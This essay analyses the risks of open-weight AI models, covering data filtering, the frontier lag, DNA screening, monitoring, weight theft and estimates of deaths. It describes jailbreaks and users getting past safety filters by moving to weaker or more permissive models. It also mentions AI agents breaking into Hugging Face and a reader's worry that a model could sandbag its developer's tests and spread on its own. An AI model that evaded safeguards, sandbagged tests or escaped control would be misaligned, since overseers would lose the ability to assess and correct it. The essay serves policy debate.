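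A stronger reply is that ignorance slows a novice down and leads to errors. A beginner doesn't know which papers matter, and a model that lacks knowledge of the field may also choose badly. Looking things up is also a poor substitute for knowing them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as experts who could search the internet. Some of that difference probably comes from how much the model had learned in training.

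Small errors add up over a long project. Suppose a piece of laboratory work involves 30 decisions and any wrong one ruins it. An adviser who is right 98% of the time would get all 30 right in about 55% of attempts, and one who is right 93% of the time in about 11%. These figures are invented, and in practice people notice and correct some mistakes, but even those mistakes would slow the work down.

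On Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, however, models gave novices no measurable help once everyone had the key paper. This suggests that the right document can replace much of what a model knows, at least when someone else has found it.

How much protection filtering gives therefore depends on how good models become at research. The model in the thought experiment would check papers against one another, catch most of its own errors and perhaps master the field in days. No current model seems to be that good, since even expert teams using Mythos 5.2 got low marks for feasibility. For now, filtering should be most useful against grade 2 help, where a beginner learns what usually goes wrong from information the model has memorized. It would do little to stop a model capable of grade 4 help, since designing something no expert has made depends more on reasoning than on memorized information.

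A developer could narrow the uncertainty by training two large models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, giving both the same search tools, and comparing how well novices plan harmless laboratory work with each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Dangerous virology and the skill of attacking software differ in ways that matter for filtering.

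| | Dangerous virology | Attacking software |
|---|---|---|
| Text a filter would have to catch | Papers on particular organisms and methods | Attack code and security papers, but also ordinary bug reports and repairs |
| Basis of the ability | Facts that somebody had to discover by experiment | An understanding of how programs work |
| How a model could fill the gap | Read the literature, or ask someone to run experiments | Read the target program and try things until one works |
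| Who loses if it is missing | Mainly people who study viruses | Nearly everyone who writes or repairs software |

Dangerous virology is a small part of biology. Even the crude word search in Deep Ignorance discarded only about 8% of the main training documents, many of them presumably harmless. Because viruses are products of evolution, a model can't always deduce from general principles how a virus will behave.

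Finding a weakness in a program, by contrast, is close to ordinary debugging. Programmers and attackers both look for inputs that make the program misbehave, whether to repair the fault or to exploit it. If a developer removed every document that mentions hacking from the training data, a model trained on the remaining code could still learn to spot these faults. Finding them also takes less reference material, because the weakness is in the program itself.

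GRAM's results are compatible with this. Deleting its cybersecurity module worked about as well as filtering out the subject, but that module learned from research papers on security, and the researchers tested how well the model predicted such papers. A model could be bad at that and still be good at finding flaws in code. The Lisp module shows that knowledge of one rare programming language can be separated, but not that knowledge of attack can be separated from knowledge of defence. Anthropic itself warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove them cleanly.

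Moonshot reports that removing hacking-related text and taking other measures lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an internal test by less than ten percentage points. That is roughly what one would expect if most hacking skill comes from general programming. To go much further, a developer might have to make its model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers want it for. Most customers would lose almost nothing if a developer left out dangerous virology.

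## Whether defences outside the model can arrive in time

Even if nobody can make an expert-level model safe to publish, society might cope with its misuse. Programmers can repair vulnerable software, DNA companies can turn away suspicious orders, and health services can contain an outbreak. Premise 4 is that these defences will not arrive in time. Closed models usually reach a new ability before open-weight ones do, and this frontier lag determines how much warning defenders get.

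### How long the warning lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index, and measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three months in October 2025.

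The figure is approximate. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 has a score of 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty, but the result still depends on the comparison used. Epoch also gives the gap as eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

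The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in computer attacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some needing ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and none had defenders.

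AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models seem to have been slower to match those jumps so far. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind on hacking. The Decoder reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

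None of these figures measures the lag in biology specifically. In Epoch's index, a short lag in one subject could offset a long lag in another, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. AISI also tests models on biology, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best ones outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. But the report's figure for the open-weight lag, four to eight months, comes from other organisations' data and isn't specific to biology.

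The lag in biology could be shorter than in hacking, because GLM-5.2 fell further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, and answering a question about a failed experiment is a short task. The lag could also be longer, because beginners often send photographs with their questions. In September 2026 Epoch tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, and the open-weight models were about seven months behind. Running the Virology Capabilities Test on successive open and closed models would measure the lag in biology more directly.

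### What defenders could do in four months

Suppose a closed model released on 1 March has a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, and an open-weight model released on 1 July has it too. If testers need a month to find and report the ability, defenders have three months left to prepare. The table shows estimates of how much they could do in that time.

| Defence | Work required | Likely position on 1 July |
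|---|---|---|
| Repairing a web browser | Find the flaws, write repairs, send them to users automatically | Mostly done |
| Repairing older systems in hospitals and factories | Test each repair on each system, and stop machines to install it | Partly done |
| Improving DNA screening software | Write a new version and distribute it to companies that already screen | Possible |
| Making every DNA company screen | Pass laws, inspect companies, reach agreements abroad | Barely begun |
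| Vaccinating people against a new virus | Identify the virus, then develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine | Not begun, since nobody knows which virus |

Software does best because a company can write one fix and send it to every user. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security flaws in one month, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

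Attackers can work faster too. A published repair shows where the flaw was, so attackers can work backwards from it to target people who haven't yet installed it. This used to take rare expertise, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, the model turned eight into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported similar results with the open-weight GLM-5.3, for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 worked from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent out, so users could not yet have installed them. A four-month warning gives a software company time to find many of its flaws, but from then on it must deliver each repair within days.

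Companies can update their screening software quickly, but making all of them screen requires legislation, and a government that started on 1 April would not have inspectors at work by July. In February 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar and Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require screening in the United States, with audits and fines, Big Think reports. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and said it would make screening compulsory if necessary. The European Union has included safeguards in its proposed Biotech Act.

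Vaccines take the longest. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, Britain began vaccinating the public that December, and much of the world waited until the following year or later. In 2021 the G7 countries set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but manufacturing and distributing it would take further months. Work on the vaccine also can't start until someone identifies the virus. A government warned that models can help with virology might stockpile respirators and improve ventilation in public buildings, which help against almost any airborne disease, but vaccine makers still wouldn't know which virus to target.

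The lag is only the last part of the warning time governments get, though. Gopal and colleagues published their hackathon results in October 2023, and governments could have made screening compulsory at any time since then. The problem is partly AI's speed and partly that governments have been slow to adopt a defence they already know about. Delaying an open-weight model by a few months would help only if governments used the time.

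### Whether open models favour defenders

Many technology companies say that open-weight models are themselves a defence. They made this case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft and published on 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

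Hugging Face had described an example eight days earlier, after AI agents broke into its systems and it had to reconstruct what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the closed models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log within the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

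Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the break-in afterwards, and it clearly helped. But the case doesn't show that such models help defenders more than attackers. A closed model would have done just as well if its developer had let verified investigators use it without the usual blocks, and Hugging Face wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The attacking agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's own models, so the case also counts against the view that closed weights are safe.

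GLM-5.2 appeals to attackers as well as defenders. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry recommended the model for defensive work, and that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals. Low prices help both sides, because small businesses can afford them and so can gangs that want to try thousands of targets. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

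Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each may be right about different defenders, since a browser company can use a new model at once, while a hospital has to wait for its equipment makers.

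Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks is long enough for a browser company to make urgent repairs, but a hospital would need much longer.

Dario Amodei's reply to the letter, written for Anthropic, focused on biology. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He said that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, whereas defending against them would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

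Saying the Covid-19 vaccines took "years" exaggerates how long they took to develop, since the US programme began in May 2020 and Americans were getting vaccinated by December. It is a fairer description of how long it took to vaccinate the world. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly a health service would respond.

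A 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, supports his general point, concluding that biology currently favours the attacker. A likely reason is that biological defences are hard to copy. Once a programmer fixes a software flaw, every user can get the fix almost free. Immunity cannot be distributed that way, and even if AI designs a vaccine in an afternoon, trials must wait for people's immune systems to respond. The letter's argument, that many people looking for problems will find and fix them sooner, therefore applies much better to software. Attackers also face obstacles in biology, including the laboratory work in which most novices failed, so the advantage mainly belongs to someone who already has a working weapon.

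### How screening works and what it misses

With vaccines so slow, the best defences against a biological attack are those that stop someone from making the weapon. The screening of DNA orders is the best known. Laboratories usually buy long pieces of DNA from specialised companies, and a company that screens works roughly as follows:

1. A customer sends in the sequence of DNA letters it wants.
2. Software compares the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
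3. If it finds a match, an employee checks whether the match is a real cause for concern, and whether the customer works somewhere with a good reason to want it.
4. The company then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may report the customer.

Screening orders against a list could stop an attacker who has learned everything else from a model, because the attacker would still need the material. It also places little burden on legitimate customers, since most orders don't resemble anything on the list.

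Not every DNA synthesis company screens its orders, and those that do apply different standards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls current practice uneven across the industry. A law in one country would also not cover suppliers elsewhere. An older report, IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, put the American share of the global synthetic biology market at roughly 40%.

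A list can contain only sequences that somebody already knows to be dangerous. Biological design tools can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that might work in the same way as known ones. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a team at Microsoft used open-source tools of this kind to get past screening, then helped repair the weakness. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubted that the repair would be enough. CSIS also expects lists to miss AI-generated agents over time, and recommends screening software that uses AI.

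One online summary, *Bioweapons*, says the repaired software detects about 97% of such sequences. That figure is unconfirmed, but it would be reassuring if correct, because someone who kept submitting altered sequences would set off about 32 alarms for each one that got through, and many altered proteins would probably not work anyway. The alarms are useful only if companies compare them, since a customer can split orders among several suppliers and look harmless to each.

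Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on the premises, so no supplier sees the order. IFP expects these machines to become more powerful and proposes certifying their security. It says cryptographic methods could let a machine check sequences against a central list, even without an internet connection.

Some threats never involve an order for DNA, so screening orders would not stop them. Anthrax bacteria occur in nature, ricin comes from a plant, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin was a chemical. Screening also would not stop someone from stealing a laboratory sample, would hardly hinder a government with its own equipment, and does not apply to hacking. Screening is most useful against the kind of person premise 1 is mainly about, someone with little money and no institution who wants a virus that is hard to get any other way.

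### RAND's layers of defence

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) sets out nine measures, including screening, against attacks that could kill at least ten times as many people as COVID-19. The measures have four aims, and open weights affect them differently.

| Aim | Measures | Effect on someone running an open-weight model privately |
|---|---|---|
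| Managing information | Three, including safeguards for open models and controlled access to sensitive AI systems | Small, until someone finds a safeguard that lasts |
| Disrupting access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | The same as on anyone else |
| Detecting misuse | Two: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs | Monitoring sees nothing, but suppliers can still share what they notice |
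| Deterring attacks | Three: early warning of outbreaks, tracing the attacker, and rapid response | The same as on anyone else |

RAND argues for several layers of defence because a determined person can get round any one of them. Someone who questions several models, orders from several DNA companies and buys equipment from several shops may raise no suspicion at any one of them, but the combination would be alarming. Only a shared system could reveal it, and no single company or government can build one.

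With open weights, such a system would lose access to people's questions to the models, its earliest source of information, and investigators would have to rely on purchases, which come later. A model could also help someone get past the remaining layers of defence. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told RAND's podcast (2026) that combining AI with biology could help people bypass the controls on materials, as well as make weapons easier to obtain and help design new ones.

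Outbreak response may deter attacks, because an attack is less tempting if the health service will probably contain it and the police will probably find whoever did it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), takes its title from this idea. The reasoning makes sense when the potential attacker is a government, and RAND expects deterrence to work best on states and well-funded groups. A cult that hopes to bring about the end of the world may not care about being caught. RAND would stop poorly equipped individuals mainly by keeping materials and information from them.

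Guerra also told Axios that freely available biological data worry her more than the data drug companies keep private. She proposes levels of access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. This would partly offset the risk from open weights, since a model can't learn from data its developer never had. But it would slow down some researchers, and it wouldn't restrict papers that are already public.

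RAND says that some of its measures will take years to build, and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The measures that work regardless of which model an attacker uses, such as screening and outbreak response, depend on laws, laboratories and trained staff. Nobody can put these in place within the frontier lag, so the measures protect people from an open-weight model only if governments begin well before anyone builds it.

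### Whether a small attack would come first

Scott Alexander expects the first small attack to make governments begin building defences, because in his view the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they start. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he points out that the non-state bioterrorism attacks listed on Wikipedia killed a median of zero people. He thinks that even if AI-assisted anthrax letters killed only two people, the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything."

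The American response to the anthrax letters of 2001 partly supports him. The United States tightened its controls on dangerous germs and toxins in June 2002. But this took about eight months, twice Epoch's estimate of the frontier lag, and the country was already alarmed by the attacks of 11 September.

COVID-19, one of Alexander's examples, supports his argument less well. It killed millions of people, yet more than five years later American senators were still introducing a bill to make DNA screening compulsory. His other recent example, the attack on Hugging Face, had a mixed effect. Within days, hundreds of companies were defending open weights, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 became an argument in their favour. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing models did not appear to cover open ones. People react to incidents, but not always by restricting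 what Alexander expects.

By Alexander's own account, the strongest objection is that no attack may happen between the model that doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the one that multiplies it by a thousand. If attempts happen at random, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−attempts per year × years).

Suppose there is one noticeable attempt every five years on average, and AI takes two years to get from one model to the other. The chance of no warning in that time is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled the rate of attempts, the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−1.2), or about 30%. These rates are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on attacks becoming more frequent.

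An attempt also has to come to public attention. Someone who tries to grow a virus and fails may leave nothing to find. Even after an attack, investigators might not learn that the attacker used a model if it ran on a private machine. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic would not have known of these cases if the users had run an open-weight model at home.

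Harm from contagious viruses is also unlikely to grow gradually. Twice as much anthrax might kill twice as many people, but several attempts to start a pandemic can fail completely before one kills millions. Alexander's fallback argument is that hacking will alarm governments even if nobody attempts a biological attack. That is plausible, but they might respond only to the hacking. They could, for example, make developers reduce their models' hacking ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but not their virology ability.

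Waiting for incidents is therefore a reasonable policy for hacking, where most of the harm comes from many small losses that people can learn from, but it is risky for a pandemic virus. Alexander argues only against spending political effort on an early ban on open weights. His argument is compatible with making DNA screening compulsory before the first attack, which would be useful whatever governments decide about open models because it also protects against people who use a closed model or none at all.

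## Whether keeping weights closed would be better

Unlike DNA screening, withholding weights protects people only if closed models would give attackers less help and nobody else publishes an equally good model. Premise 5 assumes both conditions hold for much of the harm.

### What to compare a release with

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The table applies the method to an invented case. One company published Model A's weights three months ago, and another developer is about to publish Model B, which is equally good at virology.

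| Step | Question | Answer for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | A science graduate with a small laboratory tries to grow a dangerous virus |
| 2. Existing risk | How likely is success without this release? | As likely as Model A makes it |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | The laboratory work itself, and DNA screening at some companies |
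| 4. Marginal risk | What does this release add? | Little, unless Model B is cheaper to run or easier to tamper with |
| 5. New defences | Could people defend against the addition? | Not within months, if it takes a new law or a vaccine |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | That tests show how useful each model is to a real beginner |

The answer to step 4 depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose 2 in 100 such graduates would succeed with books and a search engine, 3 in 100 with a well-guarded closed model, and 6 in 100 with either Model A or Model B, which are both open. Publishing Model B adds nothing to the risk that exists today, but Model A's release added three percentage points compared with offering the same model closed. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for comparison with a closed release, and they warn against assuming that a closed release is safer.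 If people could easily get round the closed model's safeguards, 5 in 100 might succeed with it, and Model A's release would have added only one point.

In this example the first developer to publish creates all the added risk, so two companies that finish equally capable models in the same week can each say that the other's release makes its own harmless, and both will then publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reveal coordination problems but can't solve them. The method also can't settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

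Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse, including the 2023 hackathon, and found six of the analyses incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis could still be right. They also analyzed two risks themselves, and found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but a great deal to the making of fake sexual images of real people. The first finding is now out of date, since open-weight models can turn recent browser security fixes into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the answers to change as models improved.

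### What monitoring catches

CBS News describes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, as common and relatively easy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes in *Public Safety* that experiments on open models can also reveal ways to attack closed ones. For example, a jailbreak that worked on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

Monitoring gives the developer a second chance to catch misuse when a refusal fails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help with pathogens or toxins. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim they intended harm.

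In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to its models. It banned the accounts, helped take down the network, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and the chikungunya research continued.

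In another case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters blocked this subject on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that most of the help was clerical.

The filters blocked less when the purpose was ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's filter allowed the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, scientists worked on venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep known weapons away from novices, and these projects involved new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably judge a specialist's intentions, and that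 the company has to know who its users are. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases are weak evidence about the people premise 1 mainly concerns, because the scientists had the support of institutions and laboratories. Anthropic also can't count the users it failed to notice. But monitoring let the company report the chikungunya project to the authorities, and the filters led one researcher to use worse models.

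The operator's new arrangement shows how limited this protection is. A company's refusals matter less if a user can send the same question to another model of similar ability. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would permanently give users that option, so each company's safeguards depend partly on which weights other companies publish.

### Theft and copying

The weights of a closed model can also be stolen. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Nevo, the director of a RAND research centre, whose team had studied such theft. Nevo pointed out that stolen weights stay dangerous after the company has built a better model, because someone planning an attack only needs one that is good enough.

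He illustrated the risk from employees with a calculation. Suppose 50 people can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of a leak is about 64%. This depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. The company can also give fewer people access. With ten people at 98%, the chance is about 18%.

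Outsiders are a threat too. Nevo called the infrastructure behind machine learning "shockingly insecure", partly because companies were rushing products to market. He also described an earlier attack in which hackers, probably from Russian intelligence, used one company's software updates (SolarWinds) to put hidden entry points into 18,000 organisations. They went undetected for about 14 months. The interview is more than two years old, and AI companies may have improved their security since then.

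The danger from stolen weights depends on who steals them. A government would probably keep them to itself, but an employee who posted them online would create the same danger as an open release.

Companies can also copy a closed model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. Its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even when the exchanges contain little about the subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. These are one company's claims about a competitor. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint hard to understand from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The industry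 may well be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether dangerous abilities spread this way.

Closed weights therefore offer partial protection, which may last only until someone steals the model, copies it or releases an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, so an equally capable one could appear soon.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

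Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 extra deaths a year puts a number on the comparison. It sets a world with open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons against one where all such models are closed and have good safeguards. If a pandemic killed 30 million people, as COVID-19 did, his total would require an added yearly chance of

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33%.

That is a generous reading of Greenblatt's "somewhat more than 0.1%", since exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths. Deadlier pandemics could make up the difference. With an added chance of 0.15%, for example, they would have to kill about 67 million people on average. Greenblatt says that rare, extreme events account for much of the expected harm, but he doesn't show how he reached the total. One reader thought 0.1% was too low.

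He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Leaving aside any reduction in other risks, he thought publishing the weights would be worth this only if it added about 0.1% to 1% to economic output compared with offering the same models closed, which he doubted. At 30,000 deaths, the cost would be $30 billion to $300 billion.

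The number of capable attackers matters just as much. The table uses the purely illustrative assumption that open models add 1 in 3,000 to the chance that each serious attempt starts a pandemic that kills 30 million people.

| Serious attempts a year | Added chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| 3 | 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
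| 10 | 0.33% | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 30 | 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Greenblatt says his estimate depends a lot on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. He worries that publicity for an early attack could inspire others, and compares this with mass shootings.

The estimate also depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If the safeguards prevented only half of these deaths, keeping the weights closed would save 50,000 people a year instead of 100,000. Greenblatt was also estimating the effect of having any such models open, so a developer that withholds its own model will save few of those people if an equally capable open model already exists.

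### Why he would not campaign against such releases

Greenblatt thinks open weights help prevent an AI takeover, and that this benefit probably outweighs these deaths. Researchers outside the companies can fine-tune an open model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine the model's internal workings. He also thinks open models make the public more aware of AI's capabilities and dangers, including the danger that people will use AI to carry out a coup.

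These benefits could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year because the risks he expects are so large. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. One year's expected deaths from open models are about 1/16,000 of that, so fewer people would die overall if each year of open releases reduced the larger risk by more than that fraction.

But if open releases raised the larger risk by an equally tiny amount, they would be worse on both counts. Greenblatt accepts that open weights help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad, but he suggests they might also slow progress by reducing the largest companies' profits. His conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely overall, which he admits is uncertain. He says that accepting this harm would probably make no sense if he expected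 governments and companies to handle later risks well, and that the benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

His reasoning is also partly political. Open models are popular with several important groups, and he doesn't want people who fear a takeover to spend their influence fighting open models. He would still press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly, and filter virology out of open models' training data.

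He would probably change his mind about the releases themselves once models could make AI research advance about 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less sure about models that significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them openly would probably be harmful too. Even then he might not campaign against open releases, because he guesses that large companies and governments would not want to publish such models.

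One of several objections from readers was that he overestimates how much safety research needs the largest open models. According to this objection, researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's big models and mostly worked with ones of 8 billion or 32 billion weights, so publishing only small models would keep most of the research benefit. It would also be safer, because small models become dangerous later than large ones, and a developer can leave biology out of their training data without losing many customers. One reply was that researchers also use models with 70 billion weights and will use larger ones as the tools improve. The objection is still strong, because developers could choose which models to publish instead of publishing all or none.

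Another reader doubted that many terrorists try to cause as much damage as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for imaginary terrorist plots. It produced plenty of cheap ways to do great damage without a biological weapon, yet real attacks of that kind are rare. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a lot. But he thought it was hard to be confident that nobody even slightly competent would try, and only a few attempts would be enough for his estimate to hold.

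A third reader feared that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, and that the company would then publish it without knowing what it could do. The model might then spread on its own. Open weights could therefore lead to the takeover Greenblatt hopes they will help prevent.

### What people gain from openness

Companies and users want open models for more ordinary reasons than safety research. The July 2026 letter defending them followed the release of Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as American frontier models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*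 reports that he also agreed that open weights strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

Kapoor and colleagues explain where some of these benefits come from. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own needs, including for languages the original developer neglected. If thousands of products depend on one closed model, they share its flaws, whereas altered open models may fail in different ways. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on the same open model, but a company may have retired a closed one by then. However, open models don't make the chip industry less concentrated, and some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

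Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending their records to anyone, which is an important privacy benefit. Anthropic alleges in its report that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, some of them containing sensitive information. Customers who ran Moonshot's Kimi model on their own machines would have avoided this.

But a private copy hides harmful uses just as well. Anthropic also found that someone, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it ran on local models.

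Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies or governments. Users of a closed model have to accept its developer's decisions about what it may discuss. Critics suspect that Anthropic likes this arrangement. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks' accusation of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports Amodei's reply that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but that this has never been his goal.

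Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and so does NVIDIA, which sells the chips people need to run open models. Neither interest is evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

Many of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. If a developer withholds an expert-level model, businesses can still use the best open model below that level. They lose only the difference between the two, just as marginal risk is only the risk that a release adds. That difference might be small for a hospital summarising its records and large for a company developing drugs. It would shrink if developers could publish strong general models with the dangerous virology left out.

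### The danger inside the companies

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, considers open-weight models the least serious of AI's risks, although he thinks AI may become very dangerous soon. In a reply to Amodei, he predicts that the first serious accident will happen inside a frontier company, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access makes a mistake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind. Mishcon de Reya likewise argues that the incident counts against keeping models closed, since the attack did not involve open weights.

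Sanfilippo also thinks leaks are more dangerous than releases. Developers test open models before publishing them, and by then people have usually had some time with closed models of similar ability. A leaked model could be newer and more powerful, and nobody outside the company would have prepared for it. A single employee with access and bad intentions could leak one.

He is probably right that such a leak would be worse than the release of an older model. But companies will build powerful closed models whether or not anyone publishes weights, and publishing an older model does not make a newer one harder to steal. The risk of leaks weakens the claim that closed weights are safe, and it is a good reason to improve security at these companies. It is a weak reason to publish a model that could help someone make a weapon.

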